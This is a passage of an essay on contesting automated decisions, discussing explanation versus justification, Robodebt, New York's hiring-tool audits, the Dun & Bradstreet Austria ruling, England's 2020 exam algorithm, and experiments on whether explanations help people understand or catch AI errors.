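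Even after that date, Article 86 might not apply to our lender. Annex III covers the assessment of people's creditworthiness, but the Act's preamble says that its definition of AI should not include systems based solely on rules that people wrote to carry out operations automatically. If a manager picked the lender's points by hand, the formula is probably not an AI system under the Act. The GDPR would still apply, because it covers automated processing, however simple.

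### Explanation and justification

Article 86 rests on the assumption that an explanation helps someone who wants to object. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry calls explanation "often the prerequisite" for exercising rights such as taking legal action. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argue in *Beyond Explainability* (2021) that an explanation is not enough. An explanation describes how a system reached a decision and depends only on the system, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is good by an outside standard, such as a law or a stated goal. On their account, someone who contests a decision claims that it fails such a standard.

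If the lender tells our applicant's neighbour that his postcode earned him 20 fewer points than a group A address would have, the explanation is correct, but he can dispute only the arithmetic. If the lender adds that people in group B default more often and that a lender may protect itself against losses, he can dispute those two claims as well. He can ask what the default rates are and whether they are recent. He can also accept the rates and argue that they do not entitle the lender to penalise him for his neighbours' defaults.

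Schmude and colleagues drew much the same distinction from their interviews with experts. Descriptive explainability concerns a system's technical workings, while normative explainability, or justifiability, concerns the norms and reasons behind its decisions and its use. One expert said that a descriptive explanation doesn't establish that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". Normative information could also include who is in charge and whom to contact, which a person needs to know before she can challenge a decision.

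Henin and Le Métayer's point is most convincing for challenges to a rule. Our applicant can dispute the missed payment without knowing why the lender penalises missed payments, since nobody thinks it should penalise on-time payments. A justification may also be a pretext. The lender could cite default rates when a manager chose the gap because he dislikes the area, so a challenger may still need records of how the rule came about.

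Schmude and colleagues also distinguish between contesting decisions individually and collectively, and between doing so through the courts and outside them, for example through mediation or an ombudsperson. The experts, who came from European universities and public institutions, discussed these options for a French welfare agency's fraud-detection system. They thought individual challenges mostly serve individual interests and have less potential to change a whole system. They considered collective challenges, such as class actions, more promising, but thought these had not been explored enough in EU law.

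People can also exert collective pressure where no formal channel exists. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) reports that workers on Mechanical Turk could not share information with each other about the jobs on offer. A separate tool called Turkopticon exposed how the people who commissioned the work behaved, especially those who treated workers badly, and helped workers act together for better jobs. This gave workers evidence and some collective influence, but no independent forum that could order anyone to pay them.

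The experts interviewed also raised practical objections to contestability. One expected institutions that offered it properly to be "submerged by requests". Another worried that people might use appeals to delay acceptable decisions that were inconvenient to them. The experts also said that neither explanations nor challenges would work when an agency designs a system to punish people, when it chiefly targets vulnerable groups, or when people cannot find a way to object outside the courts. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are. But these last circumstances suggest that an appeals procedure is a poor remedy for a bad policy, because the agency can keep making harmful decisions faster than people can challenge them.

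### Designing for objections

*Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) defines contestability as "openness and responsivity to dispute" and identifies five kinds of features that contribute to it: safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let affected people or third parties examine a system. At our lender, a safeguard might hold back any refusal that depends on a single disputed entry. Interactive control might let an applicant correct her record before the lender scores it, and a scrutiny tool might let a consumer group test the system with made-up applications.

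Amsterdam uses camera cars to enforce parking rules. A car photographs number plates, and software checks whether each driver has paid or has a permit. Drivers have five minutes to pay. It became clear only after the city introduced the system that some drivers had good reasons for stopping, such as unloading at the kerb. The city then added a human review of cases the software flags, and a website where drivers can see the photographs and object to a fine.

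The photographs help drivers show grounds for an objection. A driver who was unloading can point to her open van without knowing how the software reads number plates. The added review also changed how the city handles later cases, which a successful objection to one fine would not necessarily have done. However, the review does not let anyone challenge the city's decision to enforce parking with camera cars.

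Experiments suggest that people value a chance to object, but not always. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about a loan approval scenario, varying explanations, human oversight and the possibility of contesting the decision. Explanations made people see the information they received as fairer, and contestability made them see the procedure as fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

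In an earlier experiment on social-media moderation, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) found no such benefit. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and none of them made people regard the decisions as fairer or feel more in control. In their written appeals, people objected to the decision itself, the goals of moderation, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. A reviewer who can only restore a deleted post cannot address most of these objections.

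The results may differ because the settings differed. Either way, perceived fairness is weak evidence of contestability, because a company could raise it by offering an appeal form that nobody reads. A better test would give people decisions that contain known errors and count how many they get reversed.

### Contesting what nobody understands

If people needed an accurate explanation to contest a decision, opaque models would be hard to defend in important decisions. Douglas reaches roughly this conclusion in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (2025), arguing that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable to be grounds for overturning unfair decisions and that full automation should be limited to interpretable models.

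Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, argues that people can challenge a decision as mistaken, unjust or unfair without knowing exactly how the system reached it.

Outsiders can check a model in several ways without seeing its internal workings. They can check its inputs, as our applicant does with her bank statement, test its consistency with paired applications, and compare its outputs with what happened later. Walmsley cites an analysis of the COMPAS scores, which found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk. The analysts found this pattern without access to the company's secret calculations.

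As Walmsley acknowledges, a pattern of bias is easier to prove than a single biased decision, which an institution can often defend with a plausible argument. A researcher with thousands of cases can show that a lender refuses group B more often, but our applicant has only one refusal. Even if the model lowered her score because of her address, the lender can point to her short time in the job. Opacity therefore hinders individuals challenging a decision more than it hinders researchers or regulators.

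Walmsley tentatively proposes several ways to make opaque systems contestable. One is to have a person treat the system's output as evidence that others can rebut, as a judge might with a COMPAS score. This also makes clear who is responsible for the decision, although human review is slower and the reviewer may be biased too. Developers could also ask users during testing whether a system's decisions seem accurate and fair, or use successful challenges as signs of error when retraining it.

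He takes the idea of feedback partly from music services, which learn from the songs that listeners reject. He recognises that criminal justice is different because the defendant and the state want different things, and every defendant has a reason to say the score is too high. He therefore suggests that the system could learn from how often parole boards override it, or from loans that people repaid despite a poor prediction. The loan evidence would be one-sided, however, because a lender finds out that a poor prediction was wrong only if it lends anyway. It refused our applicant, so it won't find out whether our applicant would have repaid.

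A dispute in Houston, Texas, shows how opacity can keep a person from successfully challenging a decision. The city's school district rated teachers partly by scores from a private company, SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district could use low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers. SAS kept its software and formulas secret, even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal court considered whether this denied teachers due process (*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*).

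The court noted that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to check. No independent record shows how much a teacher improved her pupils' results, so teachers could not check a score the way our applicant can check her missed payment against a bank statement. Even a known error was hard to correct, because the district had told teachers that changing one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everybody else's scores. In terms of the five parts, teachers had standing but could not establish grounds, and nobody was prepared to change an individual result.

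This is strong evidence against a general claim that people can contest what they cannot understand. But the teachers had some success by challenging the policy instead of their scores. The court rejected their argument that using the scores was irrational, but let the due-process claim go to trial. It added that if secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the trade secrets protected. In a settlement later that year, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

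The difference is partly due to who had to prove what. A teacher who has to show that her score is wrong needs the calculation, but if her employer has to show that the score is reliable enough to justify dismissing her, the secrecy counts against the employer. Walmsley's claim is therefore right for faults that leave evidence outside the system, such as false inputs and biased patterns. For other faults, it holds only if the institution has to justify its decision and loses when it can't.

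### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed even though anyone could understand its rule. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the result of a public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Benefits depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, and then lost her job. For the other 13 fortnights, she correctly reported no earnings and received benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each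 fortnight she was out of work.

A person who received such a claim could challenge it, but she often had to produce payslips from years earlier to show that she owed nothing, while the government needed only its average to assert the debt. Many people therefore struggled to establish grounds for a challenge, although the flaw in the arithmetic was obvious.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set a debt aside. In 2017, one of its members, Terry Carney, decided in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. These rulings favoured the people who had appealed but did not bind the government in other cases. The government did not appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, and it kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal heard such cases in private and generally did not publish decisions made at the lower level, so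 other people who received claims were unlikely to learn that anyone had won.

Better information inside the government would not necessarily have stopped the scheme either. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way might not be lawful. Officials could have noticed the problem, found its cause and judged it against the legal standard. They had the authority to end the scheme but did not for years.

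The government changed the scheme only after people challenged it in the Federal Court. In November 2019, it stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that her debt had no valid basis. When the court approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission later recommended that the tribunal publish first-level decisions with important implications for social-security law or policy, and that the department set up a system to identify them.

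## The argument from disclosure to correction

The Royal Commission recommended publishing important tribunal decisions, presumably in the hope that people would read and use them. Calvano and colleagues have a similar hope for AI. They claim that transparency can guarantee oversight because it makes critical information about a model's training and structure "available to humans", who must understand how models work and the reasoning behind their decisions in order to intervene.

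Information can be available without anyone understanding it, so this reasoning leaves out some steps. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. What an organisation discloses about its system is true and includes the facts that matter.
2. Somebody who is able and willing to read the disclosure does so.
3. Reading it gives her an understanding of how the system works.
4. That understanding reveals the system's faults.
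5. People who see a fault can get it changed.

If all five are true, disclosing a system leads to the correction of its faults. People often don't notice how much they are assuming, because "transparent" changes meaning during the argument. Someone might reason that people can oversee a transparent system, that this system is transparent because its developer has published the documentation, and that people can therefore oversee it. The general claim is plausible if "transparent" means that people understand the system, but publication shows only that the developer has disclosed it. Calvano and colleagues make this shift within a paragraph that starts with available information and ends by calling transparency an umbrella term for "functional understanding".

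### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test of the argument because it relies heavily on disclosure. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent audit every year, post a summary on their websites and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not forbid tools that favour one group over another. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) explains that disclosure was meant to help applicants make informed choices and give employers a reason to use fairer tools.

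The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb.

In autumn 2023, Wright's team had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each as a keen applicant might. The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

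Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" human judgement, for example because the employer gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide whether this applies to them, so two companies could use identical software and only one be required to have an audit. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

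The audits that employers did post looked reassuring, since only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools break the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues point out that this may be rational. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a low ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. The public may therefore be seeing mainly the good figures, even if every published figure is accurate.

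Some of the published figures also mean very little. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 16 per cent of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of real applicants' records. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random, and another used data in which every group did equally well. The law also lets employers pool their records, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or no information about its own applicants.

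Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower figure from Wright's team, because an audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53 per cent. The later collection was also much larger.

A more general problem is that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. Suppose also that another 40 applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 45 ÷ 140 = 0.32 and the ratio would be 0.64. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.21. When Gerchick's team did this calculation for audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below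 0.8. The team acknowledges that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure would be 28 per cent.

The audits rarely reached applicants. Wright's students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. The team judged that none of the 13 distinct reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law also leaves auditors to work out for themselves how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

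Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing discrimination or increasing it. The New York City Council has since passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### A formula is not an explanation

Few job applicants would know what to do with a table of impact ratios. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian credit case decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), raised the question of whether a company that hands over the details of its system has explained anything.

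A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she was not creditworthy. CK wanted to know why, and the agency sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, this information suggested her credit was very good.

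In October 2019, another Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused because it decided that the agency had met its obligations, although the agency had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to provide the scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

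The Vienna court asked the CJEU what the law required. In February 2025, the CJEU held that the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. A company therefore cannot satisfy it by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

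This ruling rejects the premise that reading a disclosure produces understanding, at least for ordinary people reading complex formulas. Formulas can still be useful, since an applicant can follow our lender's short one, but she would need something simpler than the 300-input rule.

CK's case also casts doubt on the premise that disclosures are true. The Vienna court worried that a company could send people false information if they had no means of checking it. The CJEU replied that CK was entitled to see the credit profile the agency had given the phone company. If that profile differed from the result she had received, the agency would have to explain how it had produced the profile. She might still be unable to check the explanation herself, because an agency that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer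 may see. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still cannot directly demand to know how an agency weights their data.

The CJEU only interprets the law, so the case went back to Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since CK won her ruling.

### England's exam grades

In August 2020, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, published a long technical report on the algorithm that had produced that summer's A-level grades. Four days later, the government abandoned the grades. The people involved describe other causes for the reversal, although the timing suggests that disclosure prompted it.

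The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains how the replacement worked:

1. Teachers estimated the grade each student would probably have got and ranked the students in each subject.
2. For each school and subject, the model predicted how many students should get each grade. It used the school's past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams.
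3. The ranking determined which students got which of those grades.
4. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past years as well, the model gave more weight to the teachers' estimates.

Ofqual used a model because teachers tend to be optimistic about their students' grades. Their estimates would have raised the share of A-levels at the top grade, A*, from 7.7 per cent to 13.9 per cent in one year. Ofqual chose this model partly because it was easy to explain to schools.

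The full report is 319 pages long, according to FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020*. Parliament's Education Committee had asked Ofqual on 7 July to publish the model immediately so that the public could examine it. According to Robert Halfon, the committee's chair, Ofqual published the details only on 13 August, the day students got their results. Outsiders therefore could not look for faults in the model before it affected anyone.

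Students could see that something had happened to their grades without reading the report. The Independent's *Ofqual suggests online exams could be option next summer* reports that protests followed the news that nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than teachers had estimated. On 17 August, the government let students keep the higher of their teachers' estimate and the model's grade.

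Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, described the days before the reversal in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Scotland had already abandoned a similar system, and the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, had responded by promising that students in England could appeal using their mock exam results. At about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published rules for these appeals, which it had agreed with Williamson's office. That evening, Williamson phoned to say the rules did not match government policy.

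Ofqual's board met at about ten that night. It expected appeals to give 85 to 90 per cent of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, possibly leaving out a small number who could not appeal. Appeals would also take time, which put university places at risk. On Sunday evening, Ofqual decided that using the teachers' grades was the only orderly solution.

Taylor told the MPs that the "fundamental mistake" had been to believe the public would ever accept such grades. In a written statement, Ofqual (2020) said the approach had failed to win public confidence even though it was working as intended, and that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. Williamson later blamed the lack of confidence on "too many inconsistencies" in the grades, according to Civil Service World's *Education secretary fails to back officials over A-Level grades row*. All three were defending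 themselves, so they may have understated technical faults or exaggerated how unavoidable the failure was. But they agreed that the public's rejection of the grades was decisive, and none of them attributed the reversal to somebody reading the report.

The report did give critics arguments. It explained that small classes, which are common in private schools, were treated differently, and MPs used this against Ofqual at the hearing. But even people who understood the rule disagreed about whether it was a fault. One MP thought it obviously penalised state schools. Ofqual replied that no statistical model can reliably predict grades for very small groups, and that private schools would have had an even greater advantage if it had left all the teachers' grades unchanged.

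The disagreement extended to the model's purpose. Taylor asked the committee to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 would miss it by doing badly on the day. The model was meant to produce the same total, using rankings and statistics to select who would miss out. This may be fair to the year group as a whole, because it keeps standards the same from one year to the next. But each of the 200 could reasonably consider herself an A student, and she would get a lower grade for an exam she never sat. More detail about the algorithm would not settle which kind of fairness matters more.

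The students did have political influence. Ministers faced protests across the country and a deadline for university places, so they acted within days. The people affected by Robodebt had much less influence and waited years.

### One reader on behalf of everyone

A defender of disclosure can concede most of this, because one competent reader can find a fault on behalf of everyone, as a researcher could with our lender's formula. It took six researchers to collect and compare New York's audits, but anyone can now use their data. The CJEU's ruling has a similar logic. A court or regulator that reads the credit agency's formula can check the agency's explanation without CK having to learn any mathematics or the agency having to give its formula to competitors.

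The reader does have to be competent, though, as an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law showed. The State Comptroller published the audit in December 2025, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 possible problems. The department had not followed its own workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

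The state auditors also tested what would happen if an ordinary person complained. They called the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. This matters because enforcement depended on complaints. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, but it is too early to know whether this will help applicants.

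The other part of the defence is that disclosure can improve behaviour before anybody reads what was disclosed. If our lender knows that a journalist might examine its formula, it may remove the postcode gap to avoid embarrassment. This success is hard to observe because the journalist would then find no gap to report.

If an organisation can decide whether to disclose, fear of scrutiny may make it more secretive instead of better behaved. This may have happened in New York. One employer told Wright's team that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, since no law requires employers to disclose the biases of human recruiters. Another employer removed its audit report from its website. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer may have removed the report because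 it had stopped using the tool, or because it wanted to hide the figures.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, gives a more precise account of when disclosure works. It describes an "action cycle" in which an organisation discloses information, the people who receive it change their decisions, and the organisation notices and changes its practices in response. The cycle works best when the information fits easily into decisions people already make and the organisation can tell why people have changed their decisions.

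One of their examples is the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles display by the door. A diner sees the letter while she is choosing where to eat, understands it without training and can easily go elsewhere. The owner soon notices if he loses customers because of a C, and he knows how to get a better grade.

For a job applicant in New York, nearly every part of this cycle is weaker. She probably won't find the audit before she applies, and if she does, she may not understand it. Even if she understands it, she may need the job too much to go elsewhere. The law doesn't require the employer to offer her another form of assessment, though other laws may, for example if she has a disability. If she decides not to apply, the employer will probably never learn that a low impact ratio put her off.

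The exam grades did change behaviour quickly, but mainly because of the circumstances in which they were released. Each student received a personal result she could compare with her own expectations and her teachers' opinion. The grades had immediate consequences, many people were disappointed at once, and the government could hardly misunderstand what those people wanted. The technical report had few of these advantages.

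In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring disclosure to ordinary people usually fail. These laws depend on people studying unfamiliar and complicated subjects that they would rather avoid. Disclosures also tend to be too long, and there are so many that nobody has time to read them all, even if any one of them would be worth reading by itself.

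Wright and colleagues review research that supports much of this. By one estimate, reading companies' privacy disclosures would take each person hundreds of hours a year. Disclosures can even backfire. In one experiment, an employer's equal-opportunity statements reduced the number of minority applicants. Wright and colleagues conclude that disclosure policies help, at best, some people in some circumstances.

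This is a strong case against relying on notices to applicants. It is a much weaker case against disclosure to researchers, journalists and regulators, who choose to study a subject and can spend weeks on it. It is also weak against a short answer to a question somebody has asked, such as CK's. A law that serves these readers still has to give them something worth reading, and New York's audits frustrated even a team that spent hundreds of hours on them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that a regulator keep all the audits in one public place, in a standard, machine-readable format, and that employers preserve old audits. They had found employers and auditors replacing each year's audit with the next.

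### The argument repaired

The argument from disclosure becomes much more plausible with some added conditions:

- Somebody other than the discloser decides who has to disclose and what, and can check the disclosure against the system in use.
- The disclosure comes early enough for people to act on it before the harm is done.
- At least one reader has the skill, the time and a reason to look, and does not depend on the discloser.
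- The disclosure contains what that reader needs for her task, which may include data about outcomes as well as the rule.
- There is a standard by which the reader can argue that what she has found is a fault.
- The reader can make somebody with authority respond, whether through a court, a regulator, the market or public pressure.

Under these conditions, disclosure makes it likely that somebody will correct the kinds of fault it covers. Correction is not guaranteed, because readers miss things and authorities may refuse to act, but its likelihood is still a good reason to require disclosure.

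Suppose the law required our lender to publish its formula, along with refusal rates for each postcode group, a month before using it. A consumer organisation could find the 20-point gap before the lender used the formula to refuse anybody. If the law forbade unjustified differences between neighbourhoods, the organisation could take the figures to a regulator with the power to suspend the formula. Our applicant's neighbour, with his 18 points, might then get his loan without having read the formula.

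The same publication would not correct the false missed payment on our applicant's file. To find that error, she needs an account of the decision made about her.

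## The argument from explanation to correction

Our applicant can dispute the false missed payment once she learns that it lowered her score. The argument from explanation generalises from cases like hers to every decision that comes with an explanation.

Schmude and colleagues draw a compact version of the argument from the European expert group's 2019 guidelines, in which explaining outputs enables people to contest them. But they point out that workable explanations may be impossible for the most opaque models, that researchers have no agreed benchmarks for judging explanations, and that many systems cannot revise an output when somebody objects to it. Laws that call for explanations also leave open whether these should describe one decision or the whole system. The guidelines ask for explanations only "to the extent possible".

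The chain holds only if all of these premises are true:

1. The explanation is faithful, so it reports what actually produced the output.
2. It covers the fault in question.
3. The person who receives it understands it, and does not merely feel that she does.
4. Her understanding helps her tell right outputs from wrong ones.
5. She can act on what she finds.

Attribution methods and language models' accounts of themselves are often not fully faithful, and whether a person can act on an explanation depends on who is required to hear her. Even a faithful explanation given to someone with a right of appeal may not lead to a correction.

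### Offering an account and getting it across

"Explain" can mean trying to make someone understand or succeeding. A teacher may say that she explained fractions for an hour, and a pupil who didn't understand her may truthfully reply that nobody has explained fractions to him. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), a study of apps that assess people's symptoms, notes that the word covers both the account someone gives and the understanding it is supposed to produce. The app's explanation is meant to create enough trust for users to follow its advice on where to seek care. It could do that without telling users what is causing their symptoms, which is what they want to know.

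The argument from explanation uses "explain" to mean both giving someone an explanation and getting them to understand it. A lender can meet a duty to explain by sending a letter, and a regulator can easily confirm that it did. But the applicant can contest the decision only if she understands the letter. Someone who concludes that she can contest the refusal because the lender has explained it has switched from the first meaning to the second.

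An explanation can also succeed and still leave out the fault. Suppose the lender tells our applicant's neighbour, who scored 18, in a letter that another six months in his job would have been enough. This is true and he understands it, but it does not tell him that people in postcode group A start with 20 more points than he does.

He may fill the gap with a wrong guess. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested four ways of explaining a model. People understood well what the explanations they found easiest stated, but misunderstood what those explanations left out. A description of the model's architecture gave much more information, but people found it hard to follow and not detailed enough. So, compared with no letter at all, a short, clear one might leave the neighbour more confident that the lender treats all addresses alike.

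### The feeling of understanding

People are often poor judges of whether they understand how something works. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 in experiments that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
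3. They wrote a step-by-step causal account of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of something lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found it in experts as well as novices.

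One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants to know what to press, not how radio waves work. Likewise, a borrower who knows that paying on time helps her score may feel that she knows how the lender's model works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that trust in a source can make a shallow explanation seem deep, and predicts that such illusions will increase as people get more answers from search engines and AI.

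Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, found a similar pattern with explanations of AI. They gave people without technical training Shapley explanations of single outputs and watched how they worked out the model's general behaviour. Forty people took part in a supervised study and 107 in an online one. Participants' sense of understanding declined when the researchers examined it. They may still have learned something from the explanations, but if 90 per cent of applicants said in a customer survey that they understood their letter, that would be weak evidence that they did.

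An explanation may have an effect even if it has no content. Social psychologists had found that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a reason, even one that conveys no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a program that recommends food. It divided 30 people into groups that got no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but the study had too few participants to settle the matter. For our lender, an empty explanation might be "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria."

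Other experiments have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several, including one in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI and another in which they raised trust only if people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none.

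So an explanation does not automatically persuade people, and when they do react to one, they may be reacting to how sensible it looks. In an image-classification experiment reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants underestimated a system's accuracy if its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

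A better test of an explanation is what people can do after reading it. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes earlier work in which people learned to solve chess puzzles with an AI assistant. Those who received explanations they could act on did significantly better in later tests than those who received empty ones. Explanations can therefore teach people something, but readers' satisfaction does not show whether they have learned anything.

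### Catching wrong answers

Most experiments on explanations and decisions put people in the position of the lender's clerk, not the applicant. Participants see an AI's recommendation, sometimes with an explanation, and then make the decision themselves. The results therefore apply most directly to the person who reviews a disputed refusal.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people follow the AI more would have improved their results, whether or not they understood it. Bansal's team instead chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, with an AI that got 84 per cent right, or answered 20 questions from a law-school admission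 test, with an AI that got 65 per cent right.

Each condition had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had written.

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence got 89 per cent of the beer reviews right, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone and 82 per cent for people alone. People who also saw an explanation got 88 per cent, not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the law-school questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

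An invented example shows how an unchanged average can conceal this. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Without explanations, people accept 90 per cent of its right answers and correct 60 per cent of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84

With explanations, they accept 94 per cent of the right answers but correct only 44 per cent of the wrong ones:

0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.84

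Accuracy is the same, but people now correct about 9 of the 20 errors instead of 12. A lender could report that explanations had done no harm, even though more applicants would be left with wrong decisions.

Bansal's participants also liked explanations that did not measurably help them. In one version, an expert chose the highlights, and the system also highlighted evidence for the other answer when the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of the people who saw this version called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. The two groups were about equally accurate.

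*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares people working with an AI to whichever of the two did better alone, using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

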